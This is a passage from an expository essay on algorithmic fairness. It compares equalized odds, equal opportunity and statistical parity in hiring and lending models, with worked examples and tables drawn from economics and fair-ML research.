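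It is uncertain how often people would behave as the theory predicts. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) easily reproduced the equal outcome in a laboratory but not the patronizing one, because participants invested more than the model predicted.

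## Why equalized odds can equalize the incentive to qualify

Equalized odds gives both groups the same TPR and FPR, so their incentive to qualify, v × (TPR − FPR), is also the same if the job is worth the same to both. This is the strongest reply to the entrenchment argument. Under equalized odds, a group's current qualification rate affects how many offers it gets, but not how much its members gain by qualifying.

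Suppose an employer makes offers to 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones in both groups. The job is worth 1, and training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each group. Qualifying raises the chance of an offer by 60 percentage points, so training is worthwhile for anyone whose cost is 0.6 or less. As a result, 60 percent of each group qualifies, even if only 58 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B were qualified at the start. Before anyone has had time to train, 55 percent of group A and 21 percent of group B get offers. Once people have responded to the rule, 56 percent of each group get offers.

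Group B catches up much faster here than in the models of learning on the job, where part of the gap carried over from each round to the next. In this model, new applicants decide each round whether to train, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that their group's past doesn't affect what training costs them.

### The same employer under three rules

Equalized odds can also succeed where parity fails when the employer chooses its own cut-offs. In the earlier example with a 100-mark test and a $100,000 job, people with $40,000 training costs qualified in group A but not in group B, which left the groups at 60 and 20 percent. If group B makes up 5 percent of applicants, the three rules have these effects:

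| Rule | Cut-off, A | Cut-off, B | Incentive, A | Incentive, B | B qualified next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained rule | 40 | 80 | $48,000 | $32,000 | 20% |
| Statistical parity | 42 | 26 | $48,800 | $38,300 | 20% |
| Equalized odds | 42 | 42 | $48,700 | $48,700 | 60% |

Under parity, the employer has to lower group B's cut-off so far that people with $40,000 costs still don't find training worthwhile, because they would be quite likely to get the job without it. Under equalized odds, they do train. Both groups are then 60 percent qualified, and the employer's most profitable cut-off is 40 for each, so the government could withdraw the rule without affecting hiring.

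Group B also gains before anyone new has trained. Its selection rate rises from 10 to 43 percent in the first round of equalized odds, while group A's falls from 65 to 63 percent. Parity would raise group B's selection rate further in that round, to about 63 percent, but would leave its qualification rate unchanged. If the two groups were the same size, though, parity would also bring both groups' qualification rates to 60 percent.

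### Zhu's theorem

Zhu proved in 2023 that equal opportunity works this way throughout Coate and Loury's setting, where the groups have the same training costs and the test is equally informative about each. Zhu calls a rule ideal if imposing it on a discriminatory equilibrium immediately narrows the gap in selection rates, and if it allows only equilibria without discrimination. Parity is not ideal because it also allows patronizing equilibria.

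The proof that equal opportunity leads to equality goes as follows:

1. For any true positive rate, the employer does best by hiring the highest scorers in each group, because that brings in the fewest unqualified people. It therefore uses a cut-off in each group.
2. Qualified people have the same pattern of scores in both groups, so equal true positive rates require equal cut-offs. The false positive rates are then equal too.
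3. With equal cut-offs, both groups have the same incentive to qualify. Since their training costs are also the same, the same share of each group trains.
4. When the groups are equally qualified, the employer would choose the same cut-off for both even without the rule. Every equilibrium under the rule is therefore one that can continue after the rule ends.

The employer ends up satisfying equalized odds even though the government required only equal true positive rates. Zhu notes that the proof also works if the government requires equalized odds directly, because that condition is stricter but still permits every rule with a common cut-off.

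The immediate gain follows from where the employer sets the common cut-off. The employer won't set it above group B's old cut-off, because lowering it to that level would add profitable hires from group A and hires from group B who at least break even. For similar reasons, the employer won't set it below group A's old cut-off. Group B's selection rate therefore can't fall and group A's can't rise, and at least one of them must change. But the gap may narrow only because group A gets fewer offers.

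The theorem also doesn't guarantee that many people will qualify. The 100-mark example has one equilibrium without discrimination where 60 percent of people qualify and another where 20 percent do. If group B made up 90 percent of applicants instead of 5 percent, the employer's common cut-off would be 76, because most applicants would come from the group with few qualified members. The incentive to qualify would be only about $36,500, so people in group A with $40,000 costs would stop training, and both groups would settle at 20 percent qualified. Equalized odds would close the gap by lowering group A to group B's level. With these numbers, that happens whenever group B makes up more than about 81 percent of applicants.

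Hiring by lottery also satisfies equalized odds, but it makes TPR − FPR zero, so nobody has a reason to pay for training. Equal incentives help group B only if they are also large enough to make training worthwhile.

#### When the employer is wrong about who is qualified

*Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu 2024), the later version of the paper, keeps the theorem but adds a limit. The employer must calculate its true positive rates from its own estimates of who is qualified. Small errors in these estimates make little difference to the result, but a larger bias can let a discriminatory equilibrium survive even though the employer appears to satisfy equal opportunity.

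One of Zhu's examples can be restated with 600 applicants from group A, of whom 100 have a top grade, 200 a middle grade and 300 a bottom grade. In each grade, 100 are qualified. The employer hires everyone with a top or middle grade, so it hires 200 of the 300 qualified people, a true positive rate of 67 percent. But if the employer believes that two-thirds of group A is qualified, when only half is, it estimates that 100 people with top grades, 133 with middle grades and 150 with bottom grades are qualified, and calculates a true positive rate of 61 percent.

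Because the employer has a high opinion of group A, it overestimates how many qualified people it rejects from that group. If its true positive rate in group B is 61 percent, the two groups' rates appear to match. Group B still faces a stricter standard and has less reason to train, but a regulator using the employer's estimates would find nothing wrong.

Zhu proposes another rule that avoids this problem, first called "mistaken identity" and later "common identity". For each set of test results, the employer calculates the chance that an applicant is qualified, once as if the applicant belonged to group A and once as if they belonged to group B. It must then combine the two figures in the same way for everyone and use a single cut-off. A better result raises both figures even if the employer is wrong about how many people in each group are qualified, so the ranking stays correct. However,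 the proof requires the bias to disappear once the groups are equally qualified.

This rule treats people with the same test results alike, but the employer still needs data on group membership to calculate the scores. Zhu proves that no rule can be ideal if the data leave out group membership, because fair and unfair markets can then look identical. For example, one referee might write "wonderful" or "bad" to describe an applicant's real qualities, while a prejudiced referee might use the same words as a code for the applicant's group. An employer that couldn't see group membership might have identical records in both cases.

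### Equality at a high price

Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, prove a related result with a much shorter argument. If both error rates are the same across groups, so is the incentive to qualify, and groups with the same training costs must therefore be equally qualified in every equilibrium. This holds even if the original test works better for one group, as long as the employer adjusts its decisions to satisfy full equalized odds.

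Equal opportunity isn't enough in this more general setting. Suppose the employer accepts 80 percent of qualified applicants in both groups, but 20 percent of unqualified applicants in group A and 40 percent in group B. If the job is worth 1, the incentive to qualify is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B qualify. Group B has less reason to train because its unqualified members are more likely to get offers. Zhu's theorem avoids this case by assuming that scores follow the same patterns in both groups.

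Komiyama and Shimao also estimated what might be lost in achieving equality. They used data on 2,028 white and 782 black respondents from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, a US government survey that follows people from their teens into adulthood. They counted people with a grade average of at least 3.0 as qualified and imagined an employer that couldn't see grades. A computer program predicted who was qualified from other information collected in 1997, including school records, respondents' and their friends' activities, and where respondents lived.

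The researchers based the value of a good hire, the cost of a bad one and the value of the job on income differences in 2015, each a little over $6,000. They assumed the same even spread of training costs in both groups and searched for equilibria under four rules. These are the results for the best equilibrium under each, with welfare per applicant:

| Rule | Gap in qualification | Total welfare | Employer's part |
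|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained rule | 9.8 points | $2,339 | $1,614 |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 8.8 points | $2,305 | $1,597 |
| Statistical parity | 12.8 points | $2,411 | $1,565 |
| Equalized odds | 0 points | $1,412 | $1,004 |

Equalized odds removed the gap but reduced total welfare by 40 percent compared with the unconstrained rule. Both the employer and the applicants lost, with the applicants' part of that total falling from about $724 to $408. Welfare fell mainly because the program predicted white respondents' grades more accurately, and the employer had to give up some of that accuracy to match its error rates across the groups.

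Parity widened the gap and slightly raised welfare, although Komiyama and Shimao write in their introduction that all three fairness conditions tend to reduce welfare. They explain that parity leads the employer to set a stricter cut-off for the advantaged group, which can encourage more of that group to train.

The assumption of equal training costs guarantees the zero in the table, so the zero is not independent evidence that equalized odds works. The survey data show how well an employer could predict grades in each group, but none of the respondents was reacting to these hiring rules. The welfare figures are more informative, though they depend on the assumptions that grades measure ability at work and that differences in income measure what workers are worth to an employer.

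*Strategic best-response fairness framework for fair machine learning* (Shimao, Khern-Am-Nuai and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach into a general standard for algorithms. An algorithm meets this standard if groups that start out identical and face identical payoffs end up behaving identically, even when the algorithm learned from biased data. According to *Addressing Fairness in Machine Learning Predictions*, algorithms that use equalized odds are an exception among fair algorithms because they can reduce differences in behavior as well as in predictions.

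Equal qualification still may not end discrimination. Fish and Stark (2022) describe a hiring equilibrium in which an employer, without personal hostility, treats some candidates worse than others who are no better qualified. They show that neither equalized odds nor statistical parity prevents this.

### When qualifying costs one group more

Equal incentives can lead to unequal qualification rates when groups start out different. Suppose the employer again accepts 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones, but training costs range from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 1.5 in group B. Group B's members might live farther from colleges, pay more to borrow or have more family members to support. Training is still worthwhile for anyone whose cost is 0.6 or less, which includes 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. The 20-point gap remains as long as the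 costs differ.

A stronger incentive would raise both groups' qualification rates but widen the gap. If a better test raised TPR − FPR from 0.6 to 0.9, 90 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B would qualify. To close the gap without changing group A's incentive, the government could pay a third of each group B member's training costs, or offer them a bonus that made the job worth 50 percent more to them.

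Zhu accepts that differences between groups affect many real cases. If groups are assumed to be essentially the same, the fair outcome is clearly equal cut-offs and equal qualification. Zhu points out that without this assumption, it isn't obvious what a regulator should aim for. If group B's costs are higher because of past discrimination, an equal hiring rule may seem unfair because it leaves the effects of that discrimination in place. If the costs are higher because fewer people in the group like the work, an equal incentive may be all that fairness requires.

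Whether equalized odds at least narrows such a gap depends on how hard the job is to get. The next table uses the same 100-mark test and $100,000 job as before, with groups of equal size and training costs spread evenly from zero to the maximum shown. In each case, the employer adjusts its cut-offs until the market reaches equilibrium.

| Highest cost, A and B | Rule | Qualified, A | Qualified, B | Gap |
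|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and $120,000 | Unconstrained rule | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |
| | Equalized odds | 62.4% | 41.6% | 20.8 points |
| | Statistical parity | 62.2% | 40.9% | 21.3 points |
| $120,000 and $160,000 | Unconstrained rule | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0 points |
| | Equalized odds | 35.9% | 26.9% | 9.0 points |
| | Statistical parity | 34.4% | 27.5% | 6.9 points |

With the lower costs, the unconstrained employer's cut-offs of 40 and 60 already give both groups the same incentive. Equalized odds moves both cut-offs to 48, where training improves a person's chances slightly more. More people in each group qualify, but the gap grows a little. With the higher costs, group B's unconstrained cut-off is 80, so high that many people have no reason to train. Equalized odds lowers it to 69 and cuts the gap by more than half. Parity narrows it a little further, though fewer people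 in group A then qualify.

In the second case, equalized odds leaves a gap about 2 points larger than parity does, but 11 points smaller than the unconstrained rule does. Neither fairness condition removes the part of the gap that comes from higher training costs.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) studies criminal justice rather than hiring, with groups that differ from the start. People decide whether to commit a crime, and some groups have better alternatives, such as legal work. A person has more reason to obey the law if punishment is much more likely for the guilty than for the innocent. The paper shows that equalizing both kinds of error across groups is consistent with minimizing the overall crime rate, while other popular fairness conditions are not.

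The equivalent aim in hiring would be to maximize the number of people who qualify. On the 100-mark test, that means a cut-off of 50 for both groups, whatever their training costs, because the incentive to qualify peaks there. This cut-off satisfies equalized odds. Maximizing qualification is a reason for a government to prefer the rule, but not for an employer to adopt it, since an employer wants profitable hires and has no direct interest in how many rejected applicants are qualified. Even under the best common rule, groups with different alternatives can still have different crime or qualification rates.

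### What people have to know before they train

People can respond to a new incentive only if they know about it. In the example where group B makes up 5 percent of applicants, suppose half of the group believes the employer has adopted equalized odds and the other half still expects a cut-off of 80. Sixty percent of those who believe the rule has changed train, but only 20 percent of the others do, so 40 percent of the group qualifies. The gap falls from 40 points to 20 and won't close until more people believe the rule has changed.

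Young people may find it hard to learn this from the results. In the first round, the employer makes offers to 82 percent of qualified applicants in each group. But a young person in group B is more likely to notice the overall rejection rate, which is 57 percent for group B and 37 percent for group A. The overall figures make training look less useful than it is. An employer could help by publishing the chances of an offer separately for qualified and unqualified applicants, if it can estimate them reliably.

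The effect also depends on how many employers adopt the rule. If the others keep the cut-off of 80 for group B, people whose training costs $40,000 would find it worthwhile only if equalized odds covered at least about 48 percent of jobs. A company that was the only one to adopt the rule might see no improvement in its applicants and wrongly conclude that incentives don't matter.

### Disadvantage that begins in childhood

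A hiring rule may come too late to affect the people who most need help. A teenager whose schooling or family income has left them far behind in mathematics may be unable to qualify as an engineer whatever the job pays. Suppose 30 percent of group B reaches adulthood in this position, and the others have the same training costs as group A. With an incentive of 0.6 for both groups, 60 percent of group A qualifies but only 42 percent of group B does. A better job or a more accurate test wouldn't help the people who can no longer qualify, though better schools might keep children from falling that far behind.

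Equalized odds could still reduce childhood disadvantage indirectly if parents who qualify make it easier for their children to do so. Suppose training costs in a group are spread evenly from zero to a maximum of 1.6 minus the share of the previous generation that qualified. The maximum is 1 when 60 percent of parents are qualified and 1.58 when only 2 percent are. If the employer keeps the incentive at 0.6 in both groups, group A stays at 60 percent qualified while group B rises from 2 percent to 38, 49, 54 and then 57 percent over four generations.

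Most of the gap closes in the first generation, because even people with disadvantaged parents respond to the new incentive. The rest nearly disappears after about a century. If parents' qualifications mattered much more than assumed here, the groups could settle at different levels, as they did in the tipping-point example. Group B would then need help with training costs, as well as equalized odds, to catch up.

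## When the employer reads one group less accurately

Equalized odds gives both groups the same incentive to qualify, but the size of that incentive depends on how accurately the employer can judge the group it understands less well. An interviewer might know one group's schools and former employers well and the other's hardly at all, or a test might measure one group's qualifications more accurately.

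Suppose a test passes 80 percent of qualified applicants in both groups, but it also passes 10 percent of unqualified applicants in group A and 40 percent in group B. If the job is worth 1 and training costs range evenly from 0 to 1, the incentive to qualify is 0.7 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B qualify.

The employer can combine the test with lotteries, for instance by hiring only a quarter of those who pass. The table shows the highest true positive rate the employer can reach at several false positive rates.

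| FPR | Highest TPR, A | Highest TPR, B | Highest TPR under equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hardt and colleagues showed that equalized odds limits the employer to rates it can achieve in both groups. Here group B always sets the limit, and its TPR − FPR never exceeds 0.4, so no rule that satisfies equalized odds can offer either group a larger incentive.

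To match group B's rates, the employer could ignore the test for three in seven of group A's applicants and hire a random 80 percent of them. Group A's incentive then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and its qualification rate to 40 percent. This closes the gap without making anyone in group B better off. The gap would reopen if the rule ended, because the employer would go back to judging group A accurately. In Zhu's setting, where the test worked equally well for everyone, equality could outlast the rule.

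Statistical parity does worse in this example. Before any rule applies, 59 percent of group A and 56 percent of group B get offers, so the employer nearly satisfies parity despite the 30-point gap in qualification. If the groups are the same size and a bad hire costs as much as a good one earns, the employer can remove the remaining difference most cheaply by hiring about a tenth of the people in group B who fail the test. That lowers group B's incentive to 0.36 and widens the qualification gap to 34 points.

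The best outcome would be a more accurate test for group B, and equalized odds makes such a test more valuable to the employer. Suppose group B makes up 10 percent of applicants and a new test would judge its members as accurately as group A's. Once people had responded, the test would be worth up to 4.5 extra good hires per 100 applicants to an unconstrained employer, and up to 45 to one that must satisfy equalized odds.

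However, a better test for group A alone would be worthless under equalized odds, because the employer couldn't use the extra accuracy. *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, by Baek and Makhdoumi, cites research by Fu and colleagues in which an equal opportunity rule reduces a firm's incentive to invest in prediction and can leave every group worse off. Hardt and colleagues' hope for better tests is therefore most plausible where the employer can assess the disadvantaged group more accurately at a reasonable cost.

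### One rule for two different groups

An employer may read one group less accurately because it designed its hiring rule around another. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to cases where equally qualified people from different groups look different on paper, for example because referees describe competent men and women in different terms. In the model, the employer updates its rule each round to suit the current applicants.

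Suppose qualified people in group A score above 70 on a 100-mark test and unqualified people score below it, perhaps because the group gets more coaching. In group B the dividing line is 50. With a separate cut-off for each group, the employer could identify every qualified person, but it has to use one cut-off for everyone. The groups are the same size, scores are evenly distributed on each side of the line, and a bad hire costs as much as a good one earns. The job is worth $50,000, and training costs range evenly from zero to $100,000.

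| Cut-off | A qualified | B qualified | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 50% | 30% | Yes |
| About 58 for everyone | 42% | 42% | No |
| 50 for everyone | 36% | 50% | Yes |
| 70 for A, 50 for B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

With a common cut-off of 70, the employer rejects the 40 percent of group B's qualified people who score between 50 and 70, so fewer people in that group train. With a cut-off of 50, it hires some of group A's unqualified people, which weakens group A's incentive to train. A cut-off of about 58 would keep the groups equal, but after almost any small change in either group's qualification rate, the employer would earn more by moving to 50 or 70.

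Liu and colleagues prove that when a perfect rule exists for each group, separate rules leave no group less qualified than a common rule would, and leave at least one more qualified if no common rule is perfect. In the example, separate cut-offs also satisfy equalized odds, with a TPR of 100 percent and an FPR of zero in both groups, while none of the common cut-offs does. An employer that can't take group membership into account therefore can't adopt the separate rules that would close the gap.

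The groups can diverge even if neither has an advantage on the test. In another version of the model, qualified people are equally easy to identify in each group, but by a different mix of characteristics. A rule designed for group A might accept 75 percent of group B's qualified applicants and 25 percent of its unqualified ones, which halves group B's incentive to train. If a good hire earns the employer more than a bad one costs, the employer designs its rule for the group with more qualified people, which gives that group more reason to train. If a bad hire costs more, the employer designs its rule for the group with fewer qualified people. More of that group then trains, so the employer switches to the other group, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

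Separate rules are less reliable when no test is perfect even within a group, as is normal in hiring. The employer may then expect little of group B and set it a cut-off that discourages training, as in Coate and Loury's model. Under a common rule, group B would have benefited from the employer's higher opinion of group A. When Liu and colleagues simulated separate rules with the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, qualification rates rose for white and Asian borrowers and fell for black and Hispanic borrowers, each by less than 3 percentage points. With other invented training costs, the effects were much larger and depended on where the groups started.

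Subsidizing training was more dependable. Liu and colleagues prove that lower training costs create an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate even when the test is imperfect, though the population may not reach it. In the simulations, subsidies for black borrowers generally raised their qualification rate under both common and separate rules. Very large subsidies sometimes lowered other groups' rates, and in one case set off a cycle that reduced black borrowers' average qualification rate.

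These simulations compare a common rule for all groups with separate rules for each group. Both kinds maximize profit, and neither has to satisfy equalized odds. The simulations are therefore more informative about whether employers should be able to use group membership than about how equalized odds would perform with an imperfect test.

### When a firm learns from the people it hires

A firm might also read group B badly because it has hired so few people from that group. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, a firm judges a group's applicants more accurately when it hired more people from that group in the last round, because it has seen how those people perform and they may help assess the new applicants.

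Skill has the same distribution in every group, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus random noise with a variance of σ², and discounts what it sees according to how noisy it is:

estimated skill = observed skill / (1 + σ²)

It hires everyone whose estimate exceeds a fixed standard, τ. If P is the size of the group and q is the share of it that the firm hires, the noise in the next round is:

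next σ² = 1 / (P × q)^b

The number b sets how strongly hiring reduces the noise. When a firm hires few people from a group, its next signals about that group are noisier. Its estimates then cluster around the average, so even fewer applicants meet the standard.

The next table follows two groups that are identical except that the noise starts at 1.9 for group A and 2.1 for group B. The values P = 12, τ = 1 and b = 1 come from one of Baek and Makhdoumi's illustrations. A firm that could see skill perfectly would hire 16 percent of each group.

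| Round | Share of A hired | Share of B hired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Long run | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Baek and Makhdoumi prove that a group's hiring rate settles at a positive level if its initial noise is below a single threshold, about 1.99 here, and falls to zero if the noise is above it. If the firm's standard is too high, every group's hiring rate falls to zero, whatever its initial noise. Smaller groups need lower initial noise to avoid ending at zero, and their hiring rate settles at a lower level even when they do avoid it. With these values, a group half the size would always end up with no hires.

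Because of the threshold, a brief but large intervention can work where a long, mild one fails. In the example, hiring 5 percent of group B in a single round would start a lasting recovery. If the firm instead hired 4 percent every year for decades, hiring would decline again as soon as the policy ended. Baek and Makhdoumi also show that raising group B's hiring rate to group A's long-run rate always works if group B has a positive long-run rate. If this policy fails, no other policy that only reduces the noise can succeed.

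This result favors statistical parity, but it doesn't count against equalized odds. The groups are equally skilled, so equal true and false positive rates would also produce equal hiring rates. The outcome depends on the level at which the firm equalizes them. Under either rule, a firm could mistakenly bring group A down to 3.9 percent instead of raising group B. Both groups would then be past the threshold, and hiring from both would eventually stop.

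The basic model keeps everyone's skill fixed, so it explains a lasting gap in offers but not a gap in qualification. Baek and Makhdoumi extend the model to let applicants improve their skill through effort. People in the successful group make an effort, while effort in the other group dwindles to nothing as the noise grows. Two groups that began with equal ability end up with a real difference in skill.

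Baek and Makhdoumi also simulated a firm that used a standard statistical method to predict skill from ten characteristics of 5,000 applicants per round. With perfect knowledge, the firm would have hired 30 percent. After 100 rounds, the firm in every run was hiring either nobody or between 20 and 25 percent, and it was less likely to end up hiring nobody if it started with more data. They point out that an important reason for the collapse is that the method pulls predictions toward zero when data are scarce. In another extension, a firm can use what it knows about other groups to keep the noise below a fixed limit. If that limit is low enough, no group falls to zero.

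Competition for a fixed number of jobs makes the feedback harsher. When jobs are scarce enough, a group with a slightly lower initial hiring rate eventually gets none of them. Bardhi and colleagues also find that scarcity increases inequality in jobs where employers learn about workers mainly from their failures, such as flying planes or performing routine surgery. An employer that starts with a worker from group A keeps that worker until something goes wrong, so a worker from group B may never get a chance.

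### Performance the employer never sees

The discussion so far assumes that the employer knows its own true and false positive rates, but an employer can't observe how the people it rejects would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could bias the estimates they assume are accurate.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, and the employer hires 36 of them and 2 unqualified people. Its true positive rate is 60 percent and its false positive rate is 5 percent. In group B, 20 of 100 applicants are qualified, and the employer hires 6 of them and 4 unqualified people. The true positive rate is only 30 percent, because the employer rejected 14 qualified people. But if it believes it rejected only 4 qualified people, it calculates a true positive rate of 6 in 10, or 60 percent, and a false positive rate of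 4 in 90, or about 4 percent.

Qualifying raises a person's chance of an offer by 55 percentage points in group A and 25 in group B, even though the employer appears to come very close to satisfying equalized odds. If the gap in qualification persists, a critic might blame equalized odds when the cause was the employer's failure to achieve it.

A small trial wouldn't measure group B's true positive rate precisely. If the employer hired 20 people at random from the 90 it had rejected in group B, about 3 would be qualified on average, but finding 1 or 5 would not be unusual. The employer would estimate a true positive rate of 57 percent if it found one and 21 percent if it found five.

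*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proposes an algorithm called SELLF for this situation. It works as follows:

1. It predicts the missing outcomes of rejected people from those of accepted people, giving more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones.
2. It penalizes the decision rule if the estimated gap between the groups is more than half the permitted gap, which leaves room for errors in the predictions.
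3. It also penalizes the rule if accepted and rejected people become too different from each other. This pushes the decision-maker to accept some people it would otherwise reject, so that its predictions rest on relevant evidence.

The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations that started from real data, none about hiring. Each simulation used a different fairness measure, with a permitted gap of 0.05. They compared SELLF with several algorithms, including one that only maximized reward and a fairness algorithm with access to everyone's true outcomes, which no real decision-maker would have.

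| Simulation | What should be equal | Gap, reward only | Gap, true outcomes known | Gap, SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | True positive rate | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bail decisions | Accuracy | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| School admission | Qualification rate | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the lending simulation, three other fairness algorithms that used only accepted borrowers' outcomes left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, about as large as if they had ignored fairness. SELLF left a smaller gap, but lenders made less money. They started with 1,000 units and held an average of 1,246 under SELLF, compared with 1,625 under the algorithm that only maximized reward.

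The school simulation, based on a Brazilian national exam, is the most relevant to entrenchment because it measures the gap in qualification itself. Selection for a preparatory program raised a student's chance of passing the next exam. SELLF reduced the gap by only 3 points more than ignoring fairness did, and even the algorithm given everyone's true outcomes did no better. The students' starting positions and the assumed course of their learning mattered more than whom the program selected. Better measurement can therefore show an employer a gap that it may have little power to close.

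SELLF's guarantees also require every applicant to have some chance of acceptance. For example, an employer that never considers applicants without a degree can't learn how they would have performed. In the lending simulation, the algorithm still met the limit when it automatically rejected anyone with less than a 25 percent chance of acceptance, so small departures from this requirement may do little harm.

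### Hiring people in order to learn about them

An employer that misjudges group B because it has little experience with the group could deliberately give more chances to people whose prospects it is unsure about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) examined this approach in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. The company interviewed about 5 percent of applicants and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed.

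They trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and applied them to those from January 2018 to April 2019. A conventional algorithm chose the applicants it predicted were most likely to be hired after an interview. An exploring algorithm started from the same prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty, so it favored applicants with unusual backgrounds. Both kept learning from new results. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of all applicants.

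| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |
| Conventional algorithm with quotas | About 19% | About 10% |

The exploring algorithm had no diversity target, yet it more than doubled the Black and Hispanic share of interviews and nearly tripled the estimated hiring rate. It produced about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional algorithm, but by the end of the period the two performed about equally well. The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees didn't fall over time, which suggests that these candidates weren't turning out weaker than the algorithm had predicted.

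The quotas required interviews to reflect each group's share of applicants, which is close to statistical parity at the interview stage. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to applying the quota to each batch of 100 applicants. The algorithm had to choose about one Black or Hispanic person every time, however many strong candidates the batch contained. A quota measured over a whole year might give better results.

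The exploring algorithm used applicants' race and gender, which may be unlawful. When Li and colleagues removed this information, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring rate fell slightly.

The study used old records rather than a live trial, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done, based on similar applicants it did interview. Those estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data didn't record. But the company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, so unrecorded weaknesses probably didn't matter much. A more serious limitation is that the study measured "quality" by whether the company offered an applicant the job and the applicant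 accepted. If the company's interviewers were biased, the algorithms would have learned to reproduce that bias. Too few people had job ratings to settle the question.

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues also report that exploring algorithms learn faster when applicants' prospects change, although they had to simulate those changes. This could matter if more of group B began to qualify, because an employer relying on old data would be slow to notice and people would get little reward for training. The study doesn't measure whether extra interviews led anyone to train, or how they affected true and false positive rates.

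Equalized odds doesn't necessarily produce this kind of learning. In the example at the start of this section, the employer made its error rates match by hiring some group A applicants by lottery. This would give it a random sample of workers to learn from, but only in the group it already judged accurately. To learn more about group B, it would have to try out some group B applicants who failed the test.

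## What statistical parity costs, and whether it has to be permanent

Statistical parity can require an employer to hire people from group B who will probably fail. The employer may learn something by trying them out, but those hires can end up worse off if the failure counts against them later. In lending, for example, a default damages the borrower's credit record and makes the next loan harder to get.

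*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a single round of lending and shows when this harm outweighs the benefit of extra loans.

### The curve of benefit against lending rate

Each applicant has a credit score, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. Repaying raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and people who don't get a loan keep the score they had. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. If p is a person's chance of repaying, a loan changes that person's score on average by:

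expected change = 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Suppose group B consists of five equal-sized bands, whose chances of repaying are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent. The lender starts with the best band and works down.

| Share of group B with a loan | Chance of repaying in the last band added | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
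| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −12.0 |
| 100% | 10% | −37.5 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises while the lender adds people who are likely to gain from a loan, peaks at a lending rate of 40 percent here, and then falls. At about 65 percent, the group's average doesn't change, which they call stagnation. Beyond that, the average declines, which they call active harm.

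An unconstrained lender that earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default lends only to people with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying, who make up 20 percent of group B. Lending to between 20 and 44 percent of the group would raise the group's average score more than this lender does. Lending to between 44 and 65 percent would still raise the average, but by less than this lender does, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm.

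In their model, an unconstrained lender never causes active harm, because they assume that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to benefit the lender than to benefit the borrower. This assumption is reasonable for loans, since a bank loses the money it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only interest if the borrower repays.

### When parity helps the group and when it hurts

Suppose 80 percent of group A is in the best band, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four. Without a fairness condition, the lender gives loans to 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. How a fairness condition changes this depends on group B's share of the applicants.

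| B's share of applicants | Rule | B's lending rate | Change in B's average | Change in gap between averages | Profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Unconstrained rule | 20% | +10.5 | +31.5 | 100% |
| | Equal opportunity | 60% | +4.5 | +34.7 | 80% |
| | Equalized odds | 61% | +3.5 | +36.0 | 80% |
| | Statistical parity | 80% | −12.0 | +54.0 | 70% |
| 30% | Unconstrained rule | 20% | +10.5 | +31.5 | 100% |
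| | Equal opportunity | 40% | +12.0 | +17.9 | 64% |
| | Equalized odds | 61% | +3.5 | +36.0 | 53% |
| | Statistical parity | 40% | +12.0 | +9.0 | 45% |

When group B is small, the lender would rather make bad loans to a few members of group B than give up profitable loans to group A, so it meets parity by lending to 80 percent of each group. Group B's average score falls. When group B makes up 30 percent of applicants, lending at that rate would cost too much, so the lender lends to 40 percent of each group. Group B then does as well as it can. The gap between the groups grows least under parity, though partly because group A gets only half as many loans as before.

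Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Parity lowers the disadvantaged group's average if the group is small enough and if lending to it at the other group's unconstrained rate would lower that average. Equal opportunity can also select too many people. In the example, it would lower group B's average by about 4 points if the group made up only 5 percent of applicants.

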